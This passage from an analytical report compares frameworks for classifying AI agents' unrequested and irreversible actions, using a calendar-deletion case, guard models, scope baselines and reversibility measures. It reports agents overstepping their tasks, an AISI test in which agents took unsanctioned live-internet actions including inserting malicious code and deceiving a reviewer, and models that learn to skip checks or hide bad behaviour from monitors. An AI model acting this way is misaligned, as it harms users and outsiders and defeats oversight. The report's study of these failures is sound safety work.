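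Many existing lists mix causes with effects. For instance, they put prompt injection next to unauthorised access, although the injection can cause the access. With separate axes for cause and effect, an investigator can record both without choosing between them.

In the calendar case, the source is a failure inside the agent. The failure mode could be "flawed planning or reasoning" or "unconfirmed or over-privileged action", which includes acting without enough confirmation when instructions are ambiguous. The harm is mainly to the company's relationships with its clients. An investigator could identify the failure mode and the harm from the log and the clients' complaints, even if the companies were still arguing about the source.

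The axes are less useful for establishing what the agent knew. *AgentDoG* has only one source label for failures inside the agent, so an honest error would get the same label as deliberate defiance. The label covers hallucinations, flawed reasoning, choosing the wrong tool and "misalignment with task intent".

The failure modes partly make up for this, because flawed planning includes failing to anticipate foreseeable harm. Harm is foreseeable if a competent agent would have anticipated it, so an investigator can judge this without finding out what this particular agent anticipated, much as a court can find a driver careless without knowing what the driver was thinking.

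### Risks that originate with the agent

Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, also start from the source of the risk, which they trace to the user, the environment or the agent. Agent-originated risks arise when an agent handles underspecified, ambiguous or imperfect instructions and does something unsafe, even though nobody is malicious. This is very close to the idea of an unrequested action. Xiong and colleagues divide these risks into seven classes:

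- **Planning failure:** The plan misses a dependency or a delayed consequence.
- **Instruction-following failure:** The agent ignores the user's limits or takes them too literally.
- **Incorrect assumption:** The agent acts on an unsupported belief about, say, its authority or the consequences of an action.
- **Missing clarification:** The agent doesn't ask, even though an important boundary is unclear.
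- **Scope expansion:** The agent turns a narrow request into a broader operation.
- **Preparation-to-execution escalation:** The agent carries out something that was supposed to be a draft, test or preview.
- **High-impact default:** The agent chooses a convenient option although it is more public, permanent, invasive or costly.

The calendar agent assumed that the client calendar was a duplicate, didn't ask, and deleted it instead of doing something milder. That puts the incident in at least three classes, so the scheme would be awkward for counting incidents. But an investigator could find evidence for most of the classes in the agent's conduct, and none of them requires proof of a hostile motive.

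Xiong and colleagues use the classes to generate training examples for Vanguard, a guard model that monitors another agent. Vanguard takes in the steps so far, predicts the agent's next action and its result, and then determines whether to block the action. On 570 scenarios from LPS-Bench, a test of planning in which harm may appear only after a delay, the rate of unsafe outcomes was 84.2% without a guard and 7.5% with Vanguard. The rate was 21.1% with a version trained without the prediction task, so predicting consequences seems to matter. In practice, a guard could supply the foresight that an agent lacks, whatever the agent knew.

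This result is limited because the scenarios include attacks as well as accidents, and Xiong and colleagues don't report how much harmless work Vanguard blocked on this test. Vanguard also has a middle label for plans that carry a real risk without explicit harmful intent, but this label didn't stop the agent in the experiments. A plan to delete a calendar that might be in use could easily get this label and go ahead.

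### The reckless agent

An agent can do harm without knowing that it will and without checking. Its action is reckless if the checks were inadequate and the agent wasn't seeking power or trying to cause damage. Three variations on the calendar case show how hard it is to place such an action on a scale from error to defiance:

- The agent never considered that the calendar might be in use.
- The agent considered this and went ahead without checking.
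- The agent knew that the calendar was in use and that nobody wanted it deleted.

The version with a knowing agent changes the original facts, in which the agent made a mistake, but the 40 clients receive the same emails in every version. The classifications below are interpretations of each framework's definitions.

| Classification | Never considered it | Considered it and went ahead | Knew |
|---|---|---|---|
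| DeepMind, short definition | Mistake | Mistake | Misalignment |
| DeepMind, intrinsic reasons | Mistake or misalignment | Probably misalignment | Misalignment |
| MIT, intent | Unintentional | Unclear | Intentional |
| MIT, subdomain | 7.3 | 7.3 or 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Three axes, source | Failure inside the agent | Failure inside the agent | Failure inside the agent |
| Three axes, failure mode | Flawed planning | Unconfirmed action | Unconfirmed action |
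| Agent-originated class | Incorrect assumption | Missing clarification | Scope expansion |

The knowing agent is the easiest to classify, but only because it knew both that the calendar was in use and that nobody wanted it gone. If it had wrongly believed that the office manager wanted to drop these clients, it would have been mistaken about the manager's wishes. Microsoft makes a similar distinction by putting misread instructions and misplaced priorities in separate categories.

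The agent that had doubts is harder to classify. It didn't know that harm would follow, so under DeepMind's short definition it made a mistake. But the harm also came from its willingness to risk other people's meetings, which its designers presumably would not endorse. Under the longer definition, that looks like misalignment.

The usual remedies fit this agent poorly. Making it more capable might not help, since it had already noticed the danger, and treating it as an adversary seems excessive because it wasn't hiding anything. It mainly needs training or a product rule that makes it check when it has doubts. The criminal law of many countries distinguishes people who consciously take an unjustified risk from those who intend harm and those who fail to notice the danger. Neither DeepMind's scheme nor MIT's has an equivalent category for conscious risk-taking.

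Even the agent that never considered the matter may not have made a simple error, because an agent can learn not to check. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding system whose developers reward it for getting its code deployed, and which learns to take shortcuts when reviewers are unlikely to notice. A calendar agent could similarly learn to skip checks if its developer rewarded quick completion and never penalised damage elsewhere. Its failure to check would then have an intrinsic cause, even though it never intended to harm anyone's calendar.

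Judging agents by what they considered also gives developers an incentive to train them not to express doubts, which would make them harder to supervise. An agent that writes "this may be in use" before deleting a calendar looks worse than one that deletes it without comment. Shah and colleagues have a related worry that if developers use a monitor's warnings as a training signal, the system may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

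### What traces and logs can settle

To find out which version occurred, an investigator would normally start with the log, which records what the agent read and did, and the reasoning trace, which is the text the model wrote while deciding what to do. Khan and colleagues recommend logging an agent's goals, plans, intended tool calls, confidence scores and results, and signing the log cryptographically so that any alteration can be detected. They say that without such records, it is hard to find the root cause of harmful actions.

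In the calendar case, a good log could show whether the list of calendars included the 40 guests, whether the agent opened the client calendar before deleting it, and whether it asked anyone. That may be enough to establish that the agent acted recklessly. But a signature on the log proves only that the record is intact, not that the reasoning in it led to the action.

The trace is more useful when it contains something incriminating. If the agent wrote that clients might be using the calendar, it is hard to argue that it never considered the possibility. If the trace doesn't mention clients, the agent may still have had the relevant information, since models don't always rely on the reasoning they write down. A low confidence score would suggest doubt, but not necessarily about the clients.

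Statements an agent makes afterwards are even weaker evidence of what it knew or intended. For example, the model's later admission in OpenAI's virtual-machine incident doesn't show that it had thought about losing unsaved work before it ran the commands.

A probe could in principle detect whether the model had internally represented the calendar as active. However, someone would have to train and validate the probe, and for most commercial products only the developer, who has an interest in the result, can access the model's internal activity. Even a clear positive result would show only that the information was present, not that the model used it to decide what to delete.

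A more accessible method is to rerun the task with one detail changed. Shah and colleagues cite such an experiment on models that pander to users. Researchers asked a model to comment on an argument and varied whether the user claimed to like or dislike it. The model's verdict matched the user's view 80% of the time, so the researchers could see that the view influenced the verdict without relying on the model's explanation.

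An investigator could rerun the clean-up on a copy of the accounts, with the client calendar clearly marked as active. If the agent then left the calendar alone in nearly every run, deliberate disregard would be a less likely reason for the original deletion. If it kept deleting the calendar, a lack of information could not be the only reason. The reruns would show how the agent tends to behave, which is probably what its developer most needs to know, but they could not prove why it deleted the calendar in the original run.

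The evidence needed to tell misalignment from a mistake is also likely to be split between organizations. Shah and colleagues say that examining a model is enough to assess whether it is misaligned on particular inputs, but identifying a mistake requires looking at the setting where people use it. In the calendar case, one company has the model and another has the calendars. Unless they cooperate, an investigator may have to leave open what the agent knew and record only what the log shows, for example that the agent deleted the calendar without opening it.

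## Where an agent's task ends

Deleting the client calendar was scope creep only if it fell outside the agent's task. Someone has to decide whether it did, even if an investigator can establish only that the agent deleted the calendar without opening it. The frameworks use three baselines to determine where a task ends: what the agent had permission to do, what the user told it to do, and what the user wanted.

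The choice of baseline usually makes no difference. For example, an agent that removes a repeated meeting and then stops has done something permitted, requested and welcome. But in the calendar case, the baselines give different answers. The choice also affects published rates of out-of-scope behaviour, which range from under 1% to more than 80%.

### What the agent had permission to do

Singapore's framework relies mainly on permission. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the digital ministry's announcement, mentions "unauthorised or erroneous actions" together, but IMDA's framework treats them as separate types of harmful outcome. An erroneous action is incorrect, like the appointment on the wrong date. An unauthorised action falls outside the scope or authority that the organisation gave the agent, for instance because it acted without an approval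 that company procedures require.

Whether an action is unauthorised or erroneous doesn't depend on how bad the result is. If an agent with no authority to make payments pays the right supplier the right amount, the payment is unauthorised but not erroneous. Paying the wrong supplier is an error even when the agent has full authority to make payments.

The calendar deletion is erroneous. The agent had legitimate edit rights, and nothing suggests that the office manager's employer had a rule about deleting calendars. If the employer had required approval before anyone deleted a shared calendar, the deletion would also have been unauthorised. Counts of unauthorised actions are therefore a poor way to compare companies, because agents at a company with strict rules have more rules to break.

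Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI* lists errors that spread across connected systems as a separate concern from unauthorised actions. The cancellation emails also fit this concern, because the mistake started in the calendar and reached the clients by email.

"Permission" is also ambiguous. A computer system permits whatever it doesn't block, which is often more than the organisation meant to allow. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls it a containment failure when an agent defeats security controls to gain access, and an authority failure when it uses abilities it already has to go far beyond its task. The calendar agent defeated no controls, so the deletion could only be an authority failure.

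Bhushan, who designs authorisation systems for companies, wants software to check each action against the task and the person who delegated it, as well as the agent's identity. Bhushan also wants authority to narrow whenever one program passes work to another. Such a check might have flagged the deletion of a calendar when the task was to remove duplicate meetings. But something would first have to interpret the task, and the same difficulty arises when a product sets new permissions for every request.

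IMDA also expects users to help. According to Rahmat Lim's *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a law firm's summary, organisations should tell users what an agent can do, what data it can access and what the users themselves are responsible for. An office manager who knew the agent could delete whole calendars would have had a reason to write "meetings only".

### What the user told the agent to do

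OpenAI puts more weight on instructions. The Model Spec is its public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) requires a "clear, mutually understood scope of autonomy" that defines:

- which sub-goals the model may pursue
- which side effects are acceptable, such as spending money or using data
- when the model must pause for clarification or approval

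A product's design can set the scope, as when a user switches on automatic changes in a coding app. The model and the user can also agree on it in conversation. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London. The model replies with a list of what it will book, says it will assume non-stop flights are better, proposes a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether to go ahead.

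OpenAI also wants the scope recorded in a form that software can check, with fields for things like allowed tools and maximum cost. Every scope needs a time limit, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new one. If the model delegates work to other agents, they must operate under the same scope.

The model may not go beyond the agreed scope without asking, even when doing so seems best for the user. OpenAI tells the model to consider the user's intent when interpreting instructions, but not to pursue goals in ways that the instructions neither state nor logically require. For example, it can advise a user who is having difficulty with a peer, but it must never message the peer on its own.

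In the calendar case nobody agreed on a scope, so it has to come from the request. The office manager asked the agent to remove duplicate meetings, and the agent deleted a calendar, which is out of scope on the wording alone.

Deleting the calendar conflicts with OpenAI's rule on side effects. Even within the agreed scope, OpenAI wants the model to tailor its actions narrowly to the objective and avoid bad surprises. Its examples of side effects include deleting files and sending emails, and the calendar agent caused something very similar to both. The deletion could be defended as an efficient way to remove duplicate meetings, which would be reasonable if the calendar itself had been a duplicate, but it was not.

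In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model starts doing this in bulk without first showing the user what it will affect, even though the user explicitly asked for the deletions.

### What OpenAI kept in 2026

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the October 2026 version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. OpenAI kept the principle of following both the letter and the spirit, the rule on side effects, and the chain of command, which ranks instructions by who gave them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded the guidance on controlling and communicating side effects.

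However, OpenAI moved the side-effects rule from root level, where nobody can override it, to user level, where a user can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets the change but relays an AI model's assessment that it matters little, given what users could already do. The change would not affect the calendar case, because the office manager never told the agent to ignore side effects. OpenAI kept a related rule at root level, which requires the model to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test.

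The new version also has more detail on how to use context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article for IT professionals, the model should distinguish what a user has said from what the model has inferred. An inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank, and a one-off request doesn't become a standing preference unless the user says so. If the office manager had let the agent delete an old calendar in March, the agent could not treat that as a general preference for deleting calendars.

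Another change makes scope creep harder to identify. In 2025 OpenAI separated misaligned goals, which included misunderstanding the task, from execution errors, in which the model understands the task but carries it out badly. Its example of a misunderstanding was a model that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. The new version groups both under failures originating with the model. Mowshowitz would have kept them apart, which seems right for questions of scope, because a clearer request might prevent a misunderstanding but won't help much if the agent understood the task and then selected the wrong calendar.

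### What the user wanted

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. This gives more weight to what the user wanted than OpenAI's 2023 term "user-alignment", which covered only the goals a user specifies. To test intent more fully, one could ask what the user would have said if someone had described the action beforehand.

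The office manager would surely have said no to deleting the client calendar, so by this test the deletion was out of scope. This baseline also best allows for unrequested actions that people like. For example, most customers would probably be pleased when one of OpenAI's dots checks a shop's price-match policy without being specifically asked.

It can be hard to establish what the user wanted. After an accident, anyone will say they would have refused. The office manager may never have thought about the client calendar, and someone whose agent bought shares may realize only after the price falls that they didn't want them. It can also be unclear whose wishes count. If the manager had wanted to get rid of these clients but the employer had not, the deletion would have matched the manager's wishes and gone against the employer's.

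An agent that applies this test to itself also has to guess the answer before acting. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model can mention something the user may have overlooked, but its guess about what the user would conclude after more thought doesn't count as the user's consent. Intent is therefore more useful to people judging an action afterwards than to an agent deciding how far it may go.

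### Four versions of the calendar case

Small changes to the facts show how the baselines lead to different classifications. These classifications are interpretations, and "permission" includes technical rights and company rules.

| What happened | Permission | Instruction | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | Within | Outside | Outside |
| The employer also requires approval for deleting shared calendars | Outside | Outside | Outside |
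| The manager asked the agent to delete duplicate calendars, and it picked the wrong one | Within | Arguable | Outside |
| The manager asked about meetings, the agent deleted an abandoned calendar, and the manager is glad | Within | Outside | Within |

The wrong-calendar version is debatable because the agent took the right kind of action on the wrong object. Under OpenAI's 2025 categories, it would probably be an execution error, but someone who reads the instruction as covering only real duplicates would still call it out of scope.

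The abandoned calendar would probably never appear in an incident report, because nobody would complain. But the agent may have checked it no more carefully than it checked the client calendar. If a company judges whether an agent exceeded its task only by what users wanted, it could miss a habit of careless checking that later does damage.

### The UK institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides a clear example of an agent exceeding its intended scope with access it already had. AISI's *Incident Report* concerns a test of seven models on a cybersecurity challenge in simulated networks. AISI allowed the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse in cyberattacks.

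In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person reviewing it. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The rates below are calculated from the counts AISI published.

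| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent, so they are not independent events. The runs were not fully independent either, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The difference between the models is suggestive, but 21% is not a reliable estimate of Mythos 5's general tendency to overstep.

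AISI counted actions beyond the scope of the test, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also describes them as outside its "intended scope". Both therefore judged the actions by what the testers wanted. Much of the activity would have been acceptable if judged by technical permission alone, because the agents had internet access and did not escape their sandbox. Bhushan uses the incident as the main example of an authority failure. But AISI could not give permission on behalf of outsiders, and GitHub, where some of this happened, confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service.

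The instructions don't clearly settle the matter. Nobody told the agents to deceive people. Nobody specifically told them not to either, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes did the same when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

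AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. This matters for judging the agent's motives, but the actions were outside the testers' intended scope either way. OpenAI's rule about treating side effects as real is meant to keep a model careful when it is unsure whether it is acting in the real world, though the rule doesn't apply to Anthropic's models.

Most of AISI's changes bring what agents can do closer to what testers want them to do. Testers will have to justify internet access each time, and new monitoring will be able to block out-of-scope actions during a test. AISI also plans to check that each task can be solved the intended way. It concludes more broadly that containment shouldn't depend on a model keeping itself within its limits.

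### Can anyone compare the rates?

*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolEmu, an early attempt to measure this kind of risk. A language model simulated the tools, so researchers could test dangerous situations without building each tool or risking real accounts. The 144 test cases gave agents harmless requests that often left out important details. Another language model then judged whether the agent had done something risky. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of a sample of the failures would also be failures in the real world, so the simulated rate warrants some caution. The models are now long out of date, but later tests still use harmless requests with missing details.

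In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. They define blind goal-directedness as a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether doing so is feasible, safe, reliable or sensible in context. Their 90 tasks involve context that should make the agent reconsider, ambiguity that it has to resolve, or goals that are contradictory or impossible. Across nine models, the average rate of blind goal-directedness was 80.8%. Telling the agents to be more careful reduced the rate but left a substantial risk.

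That figure is alarming, but much of it reflects agents following instructions too readily, which is a different fault from scope creep. These agents carry out a request when the context shows they shouldn't. Many of those runs might be within the scope of the instructions, but they are still failures when judged by what a sensible user would want.

The table lists these results beside others from earlier in the comparison. Most of the studies don't use the names of the three baselines, so the labels show which baseline fits best.

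| Study | Closest baseline | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Intent | Risky failures in simulated tasks | 23.9% for the safest agent |
| Shayegani and colleagues | Intent | Blind pursuit of a goal | 80.8% on average |
| Qu and colleagues | Instruction, including what it implies | Runs with an overeager action | 0.2% to 27.7% |
| *ScopeBench* | Instruction | Runs that broke a boundary | 13.3% to 65.6% |
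| AISI | Intent of the testers | Runs with unsanctioned actions online | 8% |

These rates cannot be ranked against one another. If Qu and colleagues had counted only actions beyond the agent's technical permissions, they would not have counted destroying the credentials during the folder clean-up, because the agent had access to the folder. The studies also differ in how strongly their tasks are designed to provoke a mistake, so even two with the same baseline can produce very different rates if only one has a trap in every task.

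Company measurements have similar limits. OpenAI's grades for misaligned behaviour come close to the intent baseline. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites on a deliberately adversarial test, so the score doesn't mean the model oversteps in 17% of ordinary tasks.

Comparisons within a study are more informative. Claude Code's out-of-scope rate fell to zero when Qu and colleagues stated what the user had authorised, which in effect turned the user's wishes into instructions. *ScopeBench* suggests that this won't always work, since some models often broke boundaries there. It would help if researchers scored the same runs against all three baselines, because differences between the scores would then come only from the definitions.

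### The cost of staying within the letter

An agent that did only what its instructions spelled out would be safer in some ways but much less useful. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents are expected to fill in details on their own while carefully controlling side effects. Someone who asks an agent to book a business trip doesn't want to approve every seat, train and taxi. Users often give no instruction, for example when they paste in an error message and hope for an explanation.

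Asking about everything burdens users. OpenAI also worries that people who face too many requests will approve them automatically, though it gives no figures. OpenHands asked before continuing and still completed slightly more tasks than the permissive products, but Qu and colleagues didn't measure the time users would spend answering questions, which is a large part of the burden.

Following an instruction literally can also do harm. KIberblick describes an example from the 2026 Model Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but should ask before paying if a supplier's bank details have changed. If it paid without asking, the money might go to a fraudster. The user probably hasn't thought about changed bank details, so the agent has to notice something the instruction doesn't mention.

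That example is fairly easy because changed bank details are a well-known warning sign. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The calendar case is harder, because the agent may have had no doubts to raise.

As the London trip suggests, an agent could compromise by asking one question at the start instead of many along the way. The calendar agent could have listed everything it planned to remove, with whole calendars shown separately from single meetings, and asked the office manager to check the list. It could do this even if it had no doubts. The check would take perhaps a minute, and it would work only if the list was short enough that the manager actually read it.

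## Actions that cannot be undone

A busy supervisor can check only a few of an agent's actions. Irreversible ones are obvious candidates, because people can correct most other mistakes later. But the frameworks differ in how they use irreversibility, which may be a kind of harm, a measure of a harm's severity, or a trigger for human approval.

### Kind of harm, measure or trigger

None of the frameworks classifies irreversibility as a separate kind of harm. That seems correct, because people want agents to take many irreversible actions. A sent email can't be undone, whether it went to the right customer or the wrong one. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point with the examples of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette and one that doesn't have to break a vase to cross a room.

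Irreversibility works better as a measure of severity. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that before launching Operator, an agent that used a web browser, the company graded actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale of harm from 0 to 10. A 0 is a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

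In its framework, Singapore's IMDA tells organisations to consider how reversible an agent's actions are when they assess its risks, and to require human approval for "high-stakes or irreversible actions". The approval rule was already in the original version, published in January 2026.

In its 2025 entry on excessive agency, OWASP calls for approval of "high-impact actions" but never mentions irreversibility. A company could treat irreversible actions as high-impact, but the entry contains no instruction to do so. Irreversibility is also absent from DeepMind's four risk areas, MIT's causal taxonomy and the four characteristics of agency from 2023.

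| Framework or document | Role of irreversibility |
|---|---|
| Shavit and colleagues, 2023 | Trigger for approval |
| OpenAI's Operator card, 2025 | Measure of severity, which helps determine the safeguards |
| IMDA, 2026 | Risk factor and trigger for approval |
| Microsoft's advice, 2026 | Helps set how much approval an action needs |
| Anthropic's harm scale, 2026 | Measure of severity |
| OWASP's entry, 2025 | Not mentioned |
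| DeepMind's risk areas, MIT's causal taxonomy, the four characteristics of agency | None |

The trigger is the most useful of these roles for unrequested actions, because someone can often tell before an agent acts whether a mistake would be permanent, even if nobody knows whether the agent is making one.

### OpenAI's two rules of 2023

Shavit and colleagues proposed that the user should approve an action in advance if even a small chance of error is unacceptable, as with a large, irreversible financial transaction. For other actions, they said, the deployer can give the user a ledger of what the agent has done, but actions that the user reviews only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval.

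A ledger hardly slows the agent down, so it can cover far more actions than an approval requirement can. Its value depends on whether the user can still act on what it records. A user who learns from the ledger that the agent put a file in the wrong folder can move it back, but may not be able to recover $200,000 the agent sent to a stranger.

The rules don't define when an action is reversible enough. Shavit and colleagues also leave open how much approval should depend on an agent's track record at a task, and whether some actions, such as forming a legal contract, should always need approval.

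The calendar case is hard to classify under these rules because a single tool call had two effects. The company can restore the calendar, so the deletion could go in the ledger, but the emails needed approval because nobody can recall them. The stricter rule should presumably apply.

### Adding the extent of the damage

Microsoft advised in 2026 that approval requirements should scale with both reversibility and "blast radius", meaning how far the damage would spread. Using either factor alone would misclassify some actions. Locking every employee out of their email could lose a company a day's work even though access can be restored, whereas permanently deleting one blurred photo is trivial.

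The simplest version would have four cells. These tiers are an illustration, not Microsoft's own.

| | Affects only the user | Affects many people |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Record it in the ledger | Ask the user |
| Hard or impossible to undo | Ask the user | Ask the user and a second person |

The calendar deletion belongs in the bottom right cell because of the emails. A developer who overlooked the emails would put it in the cell above.

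Microsoft also wants fixed rules to determine when a product asks for approval, because its red team manipulated systems that asked only with some probability. Fixed rules would also help when an agent makes a mistake without being manipulated, because they apply however confident the agent is.

### When a review is worth its cost

A hypothetical example shows why irreversible actions deserve more attention. Suppose an agent is about to transfer $200,000, and there is a 0.5% chance that the payment is wrong and the money cannot be recovered. The expected loss is 0.005 × $200,000 = $1,000, so a review that takes $5 of someone's time is worthwhile if the reviewer is likely to spot the error.

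More generally, a review pays for itself when

*p* × *L* × *c* > *r*

where *p* is the chance that the action is a mistake, *L* is the loss if it is, *c* is the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake, and *r* is the cost of the review.

Reversibility matters because it reduces *L*. If the bank could recover the money in nine cases out of ten at no cost, the expected loss would fall to $100. If the agent were only moving money between the user's own accounts, and a mistake cost $10 to fix, the expected loss would be five cents, so a $5 review would be a waste.

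The rule is harder to apply than it looks. Few companies know *p*, since measuring an error rate as low as 0.5% means watching an agent make thousands of transfers. Averages can also mislead, because a firm with only $150,000 in the bank can't treat a 1-in-200 chance of bankruptcy as a $1,000 expense.

*L* should also include losses to other people. In the calendar case, the clients bear much of the inconvenience. A company that counted only its own losses would ask for too few approvals.

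### Measuring what an action closes off

Research on reinforcement learning has a more exact way of expressing irreversibility. Krakovna and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, wanted agents to avoid unnecessary side effects without anyone having to list them all. Their measure, relative reachability, compares the situations an agent could still bring about with those it could have brought about from a baseline, such as the situation if it had done nothing. The more possibilities an action closes off, the larger the penalty:

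d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0), summing over every state s in S

The symbols have these meanings:

- **S** is the set of all possible states of the agent's surroundings, and |S| is the number of states in it.
- **sₜ** is the actual state at time t.
- **s′ₜ** is the baseline state at the same time.
- **R(x; y)** is the reachability of state y from state x, between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, it is the probability that an agent acting as well as possible would ever get from x to y.
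- **max(…, 0)** replaces negative numbers with zero, so states that have become easier to reach don't cancel out states that have become harder to reach.
- **d** is the resulting penalty, the average loss of reachability over all states.

A simplified calendar case has four states. It ignores the 30-day limit on restoring the calendar.

| State | Client calendar | Cancellation emails |
|---|---|---|
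| A | In place | Not sent |
| B | Deleted | Not sent |
| C | Deleted | Sent |
| D | Restored | Sent |

From state A, the agent can delete the calendar without notifying anyone, which leads to B, or delete it and send email notifications, which leads to C. Restoring the calendar leads from B back to A, or from C to D, and deleting it again leads from D to C. An agent in A or B can therefore reach all four states, but an agent in C or D can reach only C and D because the emails can't be unsent.

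The baseline is A, where the agent did nothing. In the calendar case, the agent went from A to C:

| State to reach | Reachability from A | Reachability from C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The penalty is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. Deleting the calendar without sending emails would have had a penalty of 0, because every state is still reachable from B, so the whole penalty comes from the emails. Restoring the calendar afterwards doesn't reduce it, because A and B are also unreachable from D.

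Krakovna and colleagues also define a version in which states that take longer to reach count as less reachable. In this version, R(x; y) is the highest expected value of γᴺ that any way of acting can achieve, where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor below 1. With γ = 0.9, the penalty is about 0.07 for the quiet deletion, because restoring the calendar takes a step, and 0.475 for the deletion with emails. This version suits office work quite well, since restoring things takes time even when it is possible.

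During training, the agent receives the task reward minus β times the penalty. The designer has to choose β so that the agent will walk round the vase but still break eggs for the omelette.

The choice of baseline also matters. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it should leave alone. In one test, agents took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry person from eating it, because eating the sushi would be an irreversible change.

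A baseline in which the agent never acts removes that incentive but creates an incentive for the agent to undo its own work. When the task was to rescue a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back, because it would have broken if they had never acted.

Krakovna and colleagues got the best results when they compared each action with doing nothing for that one step and projected both forward to include delayed effects. An agent that cancelled meetings would need that projection because the emails go out after the deletion. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided the bad behaviour in all three of their main test games.

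None of the governance frameworks appears to use such a measure. Those that mention reversibility leave people to judge it. One reason is that the exact calculation covers every pair of states, and an office has far too many states for that. Krakovna and colleagues say the calculation is not feasible beyond simple grid games.

The formula also gives every state the same weight, so losing access to a client's calendar counts no more than losing access to an abandoned one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. People would then have to judge what matters most, which is also the hard part of writing an approval policy. Even without the arithmetic, a developer can apply the comparison to any tool by asking which situations nobody could get back to after the agent has used it.

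### Making more actions reversible

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose building more ways to undo agents' actions, which they call rollbacks. A rollback system needs a mechanism that voids or reverses an action and a way for people to request a rollback. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and researchers have built software that restores an agent's environment to a saved state.

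Rollbacks could also make people more willing to deal with agents. For example, two users might let their agents trade on the condition that the deal is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. Rollbacks are useful to a company even if few others have adopted them, unlike a shared communication protocol.

In the calendar case, the deletion can be rolled back for 30 days, after which it becomes permanent. The emails have no rollback. The company can send 40 apologies, which may repair much of the damage, but some clients may already have given the time to somebody else.

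Chan and colleagues accept that some harms, such as physical injury, cannot be undone and call for prevention or compensation. They give leaking sensitive information as one example of an unintended action that rollbacks might help with. This seems too hopeful, because deleting the leaked copy doesn't make the recipient forget the information.

Rollbacks may also make people careless, because when mistakes are easy to undo, developers have less reason to build good oversight and users have less reason to stay alert. Whoever runs the rollback system bears the cost. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollbacks like insurance, with premiums or deductibles for users who want the option. Shops might resist rollbacks because they can't predict demand if customers' agents keep reversing orders. Governments may have to intervene, as the United States did when it gave consumers a right to dispute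 fraudulent credit card charges.

### What went wrong in Operator

Early evidence on how many of an agent's mistakes are reversible comes from January 2025. OpenAI tested Operator, without its safeguards, on 100 prompts that resembled everyday tasks such as shopping and managing email. Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, and a user could have reversed 8 of them within a few minutes. OpenAI considered the other five irreversible to some degree or possibly severe:

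- an email to the wrong recipient
- two bulk removals of email labels
- a medication reminder with the wrong date
- a wrong item in a food order

The model is long out of date, and the sample was small. With five such errors in 100 prompts, the true rate could plausibly have been from about 2% to 11%.

The list is still useful because its items differ in how hard they are to undo. Nobody can take back the email. Someone could probably restore the labels, but it might take hours. The reminder is easy to correct, but only if someone notices the mistake before the user misses a dose.

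OpenAI's policy required Operator to ask for confirmation before actions such as making a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event, and barred it from trading stocks. OpenAI says these confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. On 607 test tasks, Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time when it should have. In May, OpenAI (2025) reported 94% for a version of Operator built on a newer model, and 100% for the financial transactions in the test.

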